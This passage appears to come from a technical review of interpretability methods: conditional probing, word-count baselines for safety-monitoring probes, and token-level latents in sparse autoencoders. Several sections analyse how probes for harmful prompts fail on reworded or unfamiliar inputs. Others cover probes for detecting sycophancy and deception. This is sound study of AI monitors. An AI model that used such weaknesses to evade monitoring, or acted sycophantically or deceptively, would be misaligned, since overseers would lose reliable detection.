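Subtracting one probe's score from another's can be misleading if the two probes succeed on different words. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an activation that encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Few words are, so a probe on this activation would score below the embedding baseline, even though the activation encodes the part-of-speech information that the embedding lacks.

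Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline vector $B$ followed by zeros, and the other reads $B$ followed by the activation $h$. With the loss in bits, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, h)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $\mathcal V$ is the family of probes, such as linear probes, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that a probe in $\mathcal V$ can reach from the given inputs. The result is the usable information that the activation adds to the baseline.

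Suppose a probe on the embedding has a loss of 0.30 bits per word, and a probe on the embedding and activation together has a loss of 0.12. The activation adds 0.18 bits. If a probe on the activation alone has a loss of 0.34, subtracting that from the embedding probe's loss gives −0.04 bits, which wrongly suggests that context made the label harder to predict.

Pimentel and colleagues' gain from context equals the conditional quantity in theory, because an unrestricted probe can always recover the word from its activation. But they estimated it by training separate probes on the activation and on the word, so their estimates have the same weakness as the plain subtraction.

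Hewitt and colleagues used their method to compare ELMo's two contextual layers, with the embedding layer as the baseline. The figures are bits of usable information:

| Label | Layer 1, plain | Layer 2, plain | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

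For parts of speech, layer 2 is 0.04 bits behind layer 1 in the plain comparison but only 0.02 bits behind in the conditional one, so about half of its disadvantage comes from information that the embedding could have supplied. The remaining 0.02 bits may not be meaningful, because imperfect training can evidently shift these estimates by about 0.01 bits. A conditional figure should never be lower than the plain one, since a probe can ignore the embedding, yet for sentiment on layer 1 the conditional figure was 0.17 bits and the plain one was 0.18.

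The difference is clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT with 12 contextual layers. In the plain comparison, part-of-speech information declines in later layers. The conditional comparison shows that the information that the embedding lacks persists much deeper, and only what the embedding already contained fades. Conditioning made the layers look more alike for dependency labels and changed nothing for named entities and sentiment.

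This correction is relevant to newer models because the current token is easier to recover from some layers than from others. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several embedding models. Accuracy started high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. Someone comparing layers without the correction could mistake this pattern for a change in grammatical information.

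Bondielli and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents are as accurate as probes on context-free embeddings. Conditional probing could also help interpret this result, because a probe on both together would show whether the latents add anything that the embeddings lack.

The method controls only for what the probe can extract from the baseline. If a deeper layer makes a word's usual tag easier for a linear probe to extract, the method counts this as added information, even when no other word was involved. A nonlinear probe or a separate input for each word would reduce this problem. Neighbouring words still count as context unless researchers include their embeddings in $B$.

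### Ambiguous words and minimal pairs

Testing only ambiguous words removes the advantage of knowing the word. If each word in the test set is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, a predictor that sees only the word can't exceed 50% accuracy, however similar the words' embeddings are. Studies of current models don't always include such words. Li and Subramani, for example, acknowledge that they didn't examine forms with more than one grammatical function, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk".

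Bondielli and colleagues selected groups of SAE latents that predict each part of speech, and found that the groups for nouns and verbs overlap on ambiguous words such as "drink", which is a noun in "the drink" and a verb in "to drink". This suggests that some of the latents respond to the form "drink" in both uses.

An ambiguous word may still have a neighbour that gives the answer away. Minimal pairs can control for this by keeping the target and its neighbours the same and changing one earlier word:

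- After the regatta, she walked back to the bank.
- After the robbery, she walked back to the bank.

A lookup table, an embedding probe and a probe on the two preceding words each give the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so they get exactly one right and score 50%. A probe that gets both right must use context from before those two words. It could still be relying on a simple association between "robbery" and the financial sense, so a good test needs many pairs with different cue words, including words absent from the training data.

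Researchers have used controlled sentences to find shortcuts in probes for grammatical structure. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on ordinary text, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. These probes learn a linear transformation after which the distance between two words' activations should match the number of grammatical links between the words.

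In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without changing the link between them. A distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell when another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", or when the verb had the wrong ending. The probes therefore rely partly on how close the words are to each other.

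Diego-Simón and colleagues also used a baseline that measures distances between the raw activations, without training a probe. The trained probes found grammatical links far more accurately overall, although the baseline matched them on "fox" and "chases" in "The cat that the fox chases moves", where the subject and verb are adjacent. Word predictability had only a weak and inconsistent effect, which is some evidence that the probes don't depend mainly on familiar word combinations.

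Rizwan and colleagues tested whether meaning outweighs shared wording by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares many of its words but means something else. A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Later layers did better, but there were failures at every layer. Models trained specifically to compare meanings were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

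These distances depend on every direction in the activation, so a layer can fail even if one direction separates the meanings well. A trained probe might find that direction. Testing the probe on the same triplets would show whether it responds to meaning when word overlap would give the opposite answer.

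## Word-count baselines for probes that classify whole texts

Probes that monitor language models for safety usually label a whole prompt or conversation, for example as harmful, toxic or high-stakes. A whole text has more surface cues than a single word, including its vocabulary, length, format and style. Researchers can test how much these cues could explain by training a classifier on word counts alone, using the same texts and labels as the probe.

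### How word-count classifiers work

A bag-of-words classifier records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. It can't distinguish "The bank sued the customer" from "The customer sued the bank", because the counts are the same. An n-gram classifier also counts short sequences of neighbouring words. If it counts pairs, it can distinguish the two sentences, because only the first contains "bank sued".

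Naive Bayes, one of the oldest ways to turn counts into a decision, compares how common each word is in the two classes of training text. If word $v$ occurs $n_v$ times in a prompt, the prompt's score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_v n_v \log\frac{P(v\mid\text{harmful})}{P(v\mid\text{harmless})}$$

and a positive score means "harmful". Suppose "kill" makes up 0.2% of the words in harmful training prompts and 0.01% in harmless ones. Each "kill" then adds log 20, or about 3.0, whether the prompt is about killing a person or a frozen computer program.

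TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that occur in few texts:

$$x_v = n_v \log\frac{N}{d_v}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts and $d_v$ is the number that contain $v$. Among 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in ten gets about 4.6. The exact formula varies between programs. Researchers usually train a logistic regression on these values. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that this is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations.

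Word counts are a natural baseline for a linear probe on averaged activations because the probe's score includes a weighted word count as one term. If word counts alone predict the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything else.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority-class baseline and the best classifier that uses only the prompt's text. Some of these classifiers use properties such as length, digits, commas and capitalised words. The probe's best score across layers is compared with the strongest baseline. Choosing the best layer slightly favours the probe, because one layer may score highest by luck, while choosing the strongest of several baselines favours the baseline.

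The choice of baseline matters too. For probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested baselines that used single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or length alone. The character sequences, which can pick up word stems and endings, were the strongest baseline.

### Probes for harmful prompts

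In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for harmful prompts on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Their probe was a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Its input was the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token.

Each training set combined a collection of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, with a collection of ordinary ones, such as Alpaca or Natural Questions. The researchers used at most 500 prompts from each collection. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted words and word pairs scored between 84% and 100%, and most exceeded 95%.

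The probes did far worse on new collections. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca plus either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows what percentage of each collection the probes flagged as harmful, for three of the seven models and both training sets:

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
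|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Most of the errors are harmful prompts that the probes missed. A boundary in the wrong place for the new data can't alone explain the results for the Llama 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, which flagged 5.4% of harmless Dolly prompts and only 0.5% of harmful HarmBench prompts. If harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, the probe would have flagged a larger share of the harmful prompts wherever the boundary was.

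Sentence type may be part of the explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate the two datasets without using the meaning of the prompts. Most AdvBench prompts are also instructions, so such a probe would group them with Alpaca.

### Harmless prompts that the probes still flag

To test the effect of phrasing directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts together with Alpaca or Dolly. These probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data but only 8% to 37% on the rewritten prompts.

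The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", because the harmful content is gone. An accuracy of 8% to 37% therefore means that the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. The probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on the phrasing typical of harmful prompts.

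The cleaned prompts support that conclusion better than the paraphrases do. The probes labelled most unfamiliar text harmless, even when it was harmful, so paraphrasing could have raised accuracy just by making the prompts less familiar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. The cleaned prompts have a smaller flaw, which is that some may be odd sentences that still resemble the harmful ones, because GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that sound or look like the original word, such as "book" for "bomb".

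The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless requests that use alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Probes in the earlier experiment flagged 5% to 21% of Dolly. The alarming words probably account for much of the difference, but many XSTest prompts are also short questions, so their form could contribute.

These failures didn't depend much on the design of the probe. Logistic regression and a small MLP also did badly on cleaned prompts. Probes on models without instruction training did badly on new collections, as did probes on the first and middle layers. First-layer probes were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar collections. In that layer, the activation at the last token depends heavily on that token and the few before it, so the way a prompt ends may have been almost enough to identify its collection.

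### What the harmfulness results show

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that a probe and a word counter use the same cues. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy on 1,000 prompts make 50 errors each. They could make the same 50 errors or disagree on as many as 100 prompts. Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes results only for familiar collections. Testing whether naive Bayes fails on the same new and cleaned prompts as the probes would be more informative.

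Even if a probe and a word-count baseline made identical predictions on data similar to the training sets, that wouldn't show whether the probe had learned meaning or form, because the two always varied together in training. Harmful prompts always had the style of one collection and harmless prompts the style of another, so a probe could learn either difference or both.

A small example shows what an SVM does in this situation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for style and one for meaning. Harmful training prompts are at (4, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). The boundary farthest from both points is where

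$$4 \times \text{style} + 1 \times \text{meaning} = 8.5$$

and the probe flags everything above it:

| Prompt | Style | Meaning | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar style | 4 | 1 | 17 | flagged |
| Harmless, familiar style | 0 | 0 | 0 | not flagged |
| Cleaned version of a harmful prompt | 4 | 0 | 16 | flagged |
| Harmful, from a new collection | 0 | 1 | 1 | not flagged |

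The probe makes both kinds of error that Wang and colleagues observed, even though the second coordinate encodes the meaning perfectly. A probe that used only this coordinate, with a cutoff of 0.5, would get all four right. The training data gives no reason to prefer that probe, and the SVM gives more weight to style because the style difference is larger.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that these particular probes rely on surface patterns, but much weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they can evidently work out harmfulness for these prompts. But the probes read activations from prompts without that question, and a model may not represent harmfulness as clearly until someone asks about it.

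### Queries with misleading wording

The probes in *Structured but Silent* classify a query by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes anything in an external system. They did better than word counts on queries with misleading wording. One such query gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The report's title suggests a live inventory lookup, but the answer is already in the query.

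The table shows how often each method got all three labels right. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. E5 is a separate model that turns a text into a single vector, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on those vectors.

| Test queries | Word counts | N-grams | E5 | Llama 3.1 8B probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (920) | 83.26% | 85.98% | 84.13% | 94.02% |
| Misleading wording (220) | 38.64% | 35.91% | 37.27% | 60.45% |

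The Llama probes scored about 11 points higher than word counts on the main test and 22 points higher on the misleading queries. Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62% on the misleading queries, so the result isn't specific to Llama. Misleading wording evidently affects the probes too, though less than it affects word counts, since the Llama probes lost 34 points between the two tests and word counts lost 45.

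The misleading wording worked better for calculation or reasoning than for changes to an external system. On the queries designed to mislead about calculation or reasoning, word counts were 44% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did point the wrong way. On those designed to mislead about changes to an external system, word counts were still 79% accurate. The labelling rule for this property depends strictly on the query's explicit verbs, so the label depends partly on word choice by definition. The probe's 97% accuracy on these queries is therefore weaker evidence that it detects meaning than its 67% on calculation or reasoning.

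### High-stakes conversations and unfamiliar text

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. Their preferred design, an attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token and how to score it.

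The first texts GPT-4o generated relied too much on particular words to convey high or low stakes, so the researchers changed the generation process and used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove samples with the most confounding words. Bag-of-words accuracy on the training data was 88.9%. Words such as "crisis" and "safety" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

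They then tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations in which a model uses tools. The KL divergence between word frequencies in these datasets and in the training data ranged from 0.82 to 2.50, compared with 0.02 for held-out synthetic texts. The probe's average AUROC fell from more than 0.99 on synthetic texts to about 0.916 on the six datasets. An SVM trained on TF-IDF values, the best of several word-count classifiers, did much worse on the new data.

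The harmfulness probes, by contrast, often failed on new collections. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues took each class from a different collection, so a probe could tell the classes apart by simple differences between the collections. McKenzie and colleagues generated both classes with the same process and deliberately varied the language, length, tone and type of text.

A probe can outperform a TF-IDF classifier without using context. If a word was missing from the training texts, a word-count classifier has no weight for it, but a probe can score it by its similarity to words that were present. A classifier trained on the average of a text's context-free embeddings would be a better baseline here, since it captures similarities between words but not context.

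McKenzie and colleagues found signs that their probes still rely on individual words. The attention probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but no longer flagged it once they removed the word "emergency". Probes that score a text by its most high-stakes token were generally worse, but they nearly matched the best designs on one dataset of doctor–patient conversations. The researchers suggest that stakes in that dataset may depend on specific words.

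### How lexical each concept is

Two probes can have nearly the same score and still rely on individual words to very different degrees. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B with AUROCs of 0.976 for toxicity and 0.975 for sentiment. A few insults can identify many toxic texts, but the sentiment of a review often depends on combinations such as "not worth the money". A word-count classifier would therefore probably come closer to the probe's score on toxicity than on sentiment, but we can't tell from the two AUROCs alone.

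*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar contrast between toxicity and sentiment inside a model, using latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Across all 25 layers, a small set of early-layer lexical latents largely explained a toxicity probe's confidence. For sentiment, individual latents explained little. The latent with the highest weight fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it reflected the kind of text rather than the reviewer's opinion.

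An insult is real evidence of toxicity, so a toxicity probe that responds to insults isn't necessarily flawed. Relying on insults becomes a problem if the probe also flags a news report that quotes one, or if someone claims that the probe detects hostile intent.

Word counts account for most of an emotion probe's success. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports 54.6% accuracy for TF-IDF, 54.5% for a probe on the embeddings and 63.6% for a probe on layer 11, where chance is 10%. TF-IDF therefore achieves 83% of the layer-11 probe's improvement over chance. A control with shuffled training labels scored 10.6%, close to chance, but it did not measure how much the words contribute.

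### Verbs and Bloom's taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational questions into six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained probes on 1,128 labelled questions, 188 at each level. The verb is the obvious confound, because "define" and "list" are typical of remembering, "justify" of evaluating and "design" of creating.

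The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, 62% for a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, and 16.7% for chance. The probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the text classifiers confused distant levels more often. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that surface vocabulary provides part of the signal but doesn't fully explain the probes' success.

The remaining 17 points may not reflect cognitive complexity. TF-IDF had fewer than 1,000 training questions from which to learn the relevant verbs, so "enumerate" might appear in them once or never. The model already represents "enumerate" as similar to "list", and a probe can use this similarity. Such similarities could also explain why the probes' errors are more orderly, if verbs for neighbouring levels have similar meanings.

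The layers at which the information appears fit this explanation. The probe reached 90% accuracy by the second of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B and by the fourth of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, although it needed 11 layers in Gemma 3 4B. The probes also confused "apply" with "create", which aren't neighbouring levels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute this to the questions at both levels, which often give instructions as commands. Testing the probes on verbs absent from the training questions, and on questions that use an untypical verb for their level, would help distinguish between these explanations.

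Length is a less likely confound here, but the study doesn't rule it out. The test for differences in length between levels gave p = 0.053, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A classifier trained on length alone would show more directly how well length predicts the level.

### Sycophancy, deception and truth

Word-count comparisons seem to be rarer for probes that detect deception or truthfulness. A close relative is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared activation probes with TF-IDF classifiers trained on the models' responses:

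| Model | Questions | TF-IDF AUROC | Probe's lead over TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | factual | 0.88 | 0.03–0.08 across both sets |
| Llama 3.1 8B | opinion | 0.84 | |
| Gemma 3 12B | factual | 0.97 | 0.01–0.03 across both sets |
| Gemma 3 12B | opinion | 0.91 | |

The paper concludes that Gemma's sycophantic responses can be recognised from their text, and that the probe may partly rely on the same textual cues. On Gemma's factual questions, even a perfect probe could beat the word-count baseline by only 0.03, so this dataset can't show much about whether the probe detects anything beyond word choice.

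For Llama, the probe's larger lead shows only that it extracts something that this word-count classifier doesn't. The paper's inference that the activations contain some information beyond the text goes too far, because the model computes its activations from the text.

For deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) points to a different lexical risk, the choice of instructions used to produce the training data. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on activations from responses consisting of true facts, given after instructions to be honest or deceptive. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe read. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance on other datasets, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

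If the same facts follow both instructions, word counts from the response can't separate the two classes. But the activations in the response also reflect the instructions that came before it, and word counts that included those instructions could identify the class perfectly. The probe might therefore learn traces of their wording. The large effect of the instruction pair is consistent with this, but different pairs may also describe different kinds of deception. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the kind of deception the same and varying only the wording.

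*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found that individual latents predicted a truthfulness probe's confidence best in the middle layers, whereas they predicted toxicity well at every depth. This indirectly suggests that the truthfulness probe relies less on simple early cues, but it doesn't replace a comparison with word counts on the same statements.

### Which test designs are informative

If a word-count baseline scores 95% on a dataset, researchers can't learn much about a probe from even a high score there. The most useful datasets keep the vocabulary constant while the label changes. Matched pairs can do this, but only if their words match too. McKenzie and colleagues matched the topic, user role, tone and length of their synthetic pairs, yet one pair contrasts illegal chemical dumping with a school composting project, and word counts can easily separate such texts. Researchers can check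 their pairs by running the baseline on them, and it should score close to chance.

The same contrast is useful in training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained its probes on all 450 XSTest prompts, which include both safe and unsafe requests with alarming words. A probe can't solve that task just by responding to words such as "kill", so training is more likely to produce one that uses their context. The probe could still learn other differences in how XSTest's creators phrased the two classes, so the study also uses an independent test set.

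Misleading queries are an even stricter test because a detector that relies on the surface cue should score below chance on them. Running the word-count baseline on these queries shows whether they work as intended.

New datasets are most informative when each contains both classes. If every harmful test prompt comes from HarmBench and every harmless one from Dolly, a probe could succeed or fail because of the style of those collections. The baselines should be tested on the same new data as the probe, and one of them should use averaged word embeddings, because a probe could outperform word counts by recognizing synonyms without using context.

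## Why sparse autoencoders assign latents to frequent tokens and phrases

A probe can pick up surface cues because certain words often appear with certain labels in its training data. SAEs are trained without labels, but many of their latents also respond to single tokens or short phrases. Dooms and Wilhelm argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that this happens because a few tokens and phrases occur far more often than others in the text used to train SAEs.

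### How frequency affects which latents an SAE learns

SAE training lowers the average reconstruction error over all positions. If a latent fires at a fraction $p$ of positions and reduces the squared error by $g$ each time, it lowers the average by $p \times g$. A latent that removes a little error at many positions can therefore lower the average more than one that removes a lot at a few.

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, while the concept of insurance fraud is present at 0.01% of positions. If each has a latent that removes one unit of squared error whenever it fires, the "the" latent lowers the average squared error per token by 0.05 and the fraud latent lowers it by 0.0001. The fraud latent would have to remove 500 times as much error at each occurrence to lower the average by the same amount.

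The latent for "the" also gets far more training examples. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their SAEs on batches of 4,096 activations. At these rates, an average batch contains 205 examples of "the" and 0.4 examples of fraud, so about two in three batches contain no examples of fraud.

Even a second latent for "the" can reduce the average error more than the fraud latent does. Suppose one "the" in 50 occurs in mathematical prose, and a separate latent for those cases removes another 0.2 units of error from each. It fires at 0.1% of positions and lowers the average error by 0.0002, twice as much as the fraud latent. This may be why one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the".

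The sparsity penalty doesn't correct the imbalance. A latent adds to the penalty only when it fires, so its penalty and its benefit both grow with frequency. If each firing adds $c$ to the penalty, the net gain is $p(g-c)$, which is still 500 times larger for "the".

Even for a word as frequent as "the", one latent can help at every occurrence only if the activations there are similar. In GPT-2 small they tend to be, because the last few tokens strongly influence the model's activations.

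A sparse autoencoder can also assign a latent to a concept that is present throughout 2% of all texts, because the loss does not depend on whether a latent represents a word. This is consistent with the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script and DNA sequences. But most concepts that interest researchers are much more specific, and therefore much rarer than common words.

### The imbalance in the training text

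Dooms and Wilhelm counted n-grams of tokens in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Many short n-grams were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one.

They also point out that every training text begins with a marker, so the first token is processed with only the marker before it, the second with the marker and one token before it, and so on. Since attention uses only the current and earlier positions, the activation at the first token is identical whenever a text opens with that token, and the SAE is trained on the same vector many times. However, their training texts were 256 tokens long, so these exact repeats are a small part of the data. For nearly all positions, the explanation depends on activations in the middle of a text being similar to those of the phrase on its own.

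If SAEs memorise common tokens, they should reconstruct those tokens better than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, by running single tokens through the model. In layers 5, 8 and 11, reconstruction error fell as the token's frequency rose. More frequent tokens also activated fewer latents, as expected if the SAEs had latents specifically for them. The effect was weaker for two-token phrases, probably because these consist of common tokens that the SAEs already reconstruct well.

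These results fit the explanation but don't isolate frequency as the cause. Many common tokens are short function words or punctuation, so they differ from rare tokens in more than frequency. A controlled test could train two SAEs on the same activations but sample some tokens' activations less often for one of them.

### How many latents respond to tokens and phrases

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in RES-JB reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token phrases. One latent can do both. They don't explain how they arrived at these percentages, but they report several related counts.

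For one of these counts, they tried to predict which tokens would activate each latent in layer 8. They found that 76% of the latents could be activated by a single token placed after the start marker. Among those latents, the prediction matched the top token for 39% and at least one of the latent's tokens for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of all latents, so the estimate of 35% to 45% falls between the two.

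These counts may overstate how many latents are purely lexical, because a latent that responds to an isolated token may represent something broader. For example, a finance latent could fire on "mortgage" by itself, since the word is good evidence that a text is about finance. A minority of latents in layer 8 clearly need more than a common phrase, since they didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found the meanings of these latents more interesting.

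They also labelled the first 21 latents of the layer-8 SAE by hand:

| What the latent responds to | Latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One token, or forms of one word | 9 | "told" |
| A group of tokens | 4 | "weeks", "months", "years" |
| A group of two-token phrases | 3 | the token after "sorry" or "apologize" |
| At least partly wider context, or unclear | 5 | words for fame, in certain contexts |

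Nine out of 21 is 43%, but with a sample this small the true share could be from about 22% to 66%. The line between a group of tokens and a concept is also debatable. For example, one latent in the second row responds to "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", and someone could reasonably call it a latent for solving problems.

Dictionary size affects how specific latents are to particular tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm ran every vocabulary entry through the model and counted how many entries strongly activated each latent (a value above 5) in layer-8 SAEs of different sizes. Small dictionaries have no room for latents that represent single tokens or small sets of them. Latents in medium-sized dictionaries respond to several tokens, and those in larger ones respond to fewer. Someone who trains a larger SAE to find a better finance latent may therefore get separate latents for "loan", "mortgage"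 and "bank".

All these counts come from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and most come from a single layer. They are good evidence that token latents can take up much of a dictionary, but the percentages may differ in other models.

### Giving each token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to reconstruct the token separately. Their tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE. At a position with token $t$ and latents $z$, the reconstruction of the activation is

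$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The only change is the last term, which adds the table's vector for the current token. At "bank", the table supplies a typical "bank" vector, so the latents only have to represent the difference between that vector and the actual activation.

In the earlier example, the table would remove most of the error that the "the" latent removed. That latent would be worth very little, while the fraud latent would still be worth 0.0001. Token frequency matters less because the SAE no longer needs latents for what the token alone predicts.

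Dooms and Wilhelm initialized each token's vector in the table to half the activation that the token produces by itself after the start marker, then trained it. Each vector changes only when its token occurs, so the table trains slowly. They therefore used a learning rate up to 100 times higher than for the rest of the SAE.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary SAEs for the same reconstruction quality. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached an ordinary SAE's final quality 6 to 10 times faster, and the lookup table added only 3% to 5% to training time for the same amount of data.

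This comparison slightly favours the tokenized SAE. Its table adds 50,257 vectors to the 12,288 latents, and one table vector is active at every position without counting toward sparsity. If about 30 latents are active, one uncounted vector can't explain a 25% reduction in active latents, but the much larger total number of vectors might. An ordinary SAE with as many latents as the table and dictionary combined would be a fairer comparison.

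The table did reduce the number of token latents. Fewer than 5% of the latents in any of the tokenized SAEs responded strongly to a single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from. Complexity runs from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

| SAE | Lookup table | Complexity | Consistency |
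|---|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | no | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | no | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard | yes | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | no | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | yes | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Dooms and Wilhelm caution that the sample is small. RES-JB also complicates the comparison, because it has no table but still scored 2.5 for complexity, much closer to the tokenized SAEs than to the two ordinary SAEs they trained. Training an ordinary SAE differently might therefore achieve part of the improvement.

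The table mostly shifts token dependence rather than removing it. The encoder still reads the full activation, including its information about the current token, so a latent can still respond to a token if that helps. Many latents also seem to respond to short phrases instead of single tokens. Among the first 25 latents of one tokenized SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm described only one as having an overall theme (movie storylines). Most of the others that they could classify respond to parts of words, pairs of tokens or simple patterns such as a number followed by "feet" or "meters". Another latent in the same SAE responds to "credit" and "banks" in phrases of two or three tokens, and could easily be mistaken for a finance latent even though it responds to local wording.

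Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to phrases. The 50,257 tokens form about 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the table could include only common ones, and longer phrases would remain a possible cue.

### Rewarding latents that stay active

The current word changes at almost every position, while the subject of a text usually stays the same for many sentences. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) use this difference to separate information about the word from information about the subject. They designate 20% of the latents as high-level and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation both from the high-level latents alone and from all the latents. They also add a loss term that encourages the high-level latents to be similar at neighbouring positions.

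Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level latents at position $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring positions, the further term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus the same expression with the roles of $t$ and $t-1$ exchanged. It is small when a position resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles positions in other texts. With two texts, similarities of 0.8 to its own neighbour and 0.2 to the other text's position give a loss of 0.44. If both similarities are 0.2, the loss is 0.69. A latent that fires on "bank" and goes silent at the next token doesn't help, and neither does one that fires everywhere.

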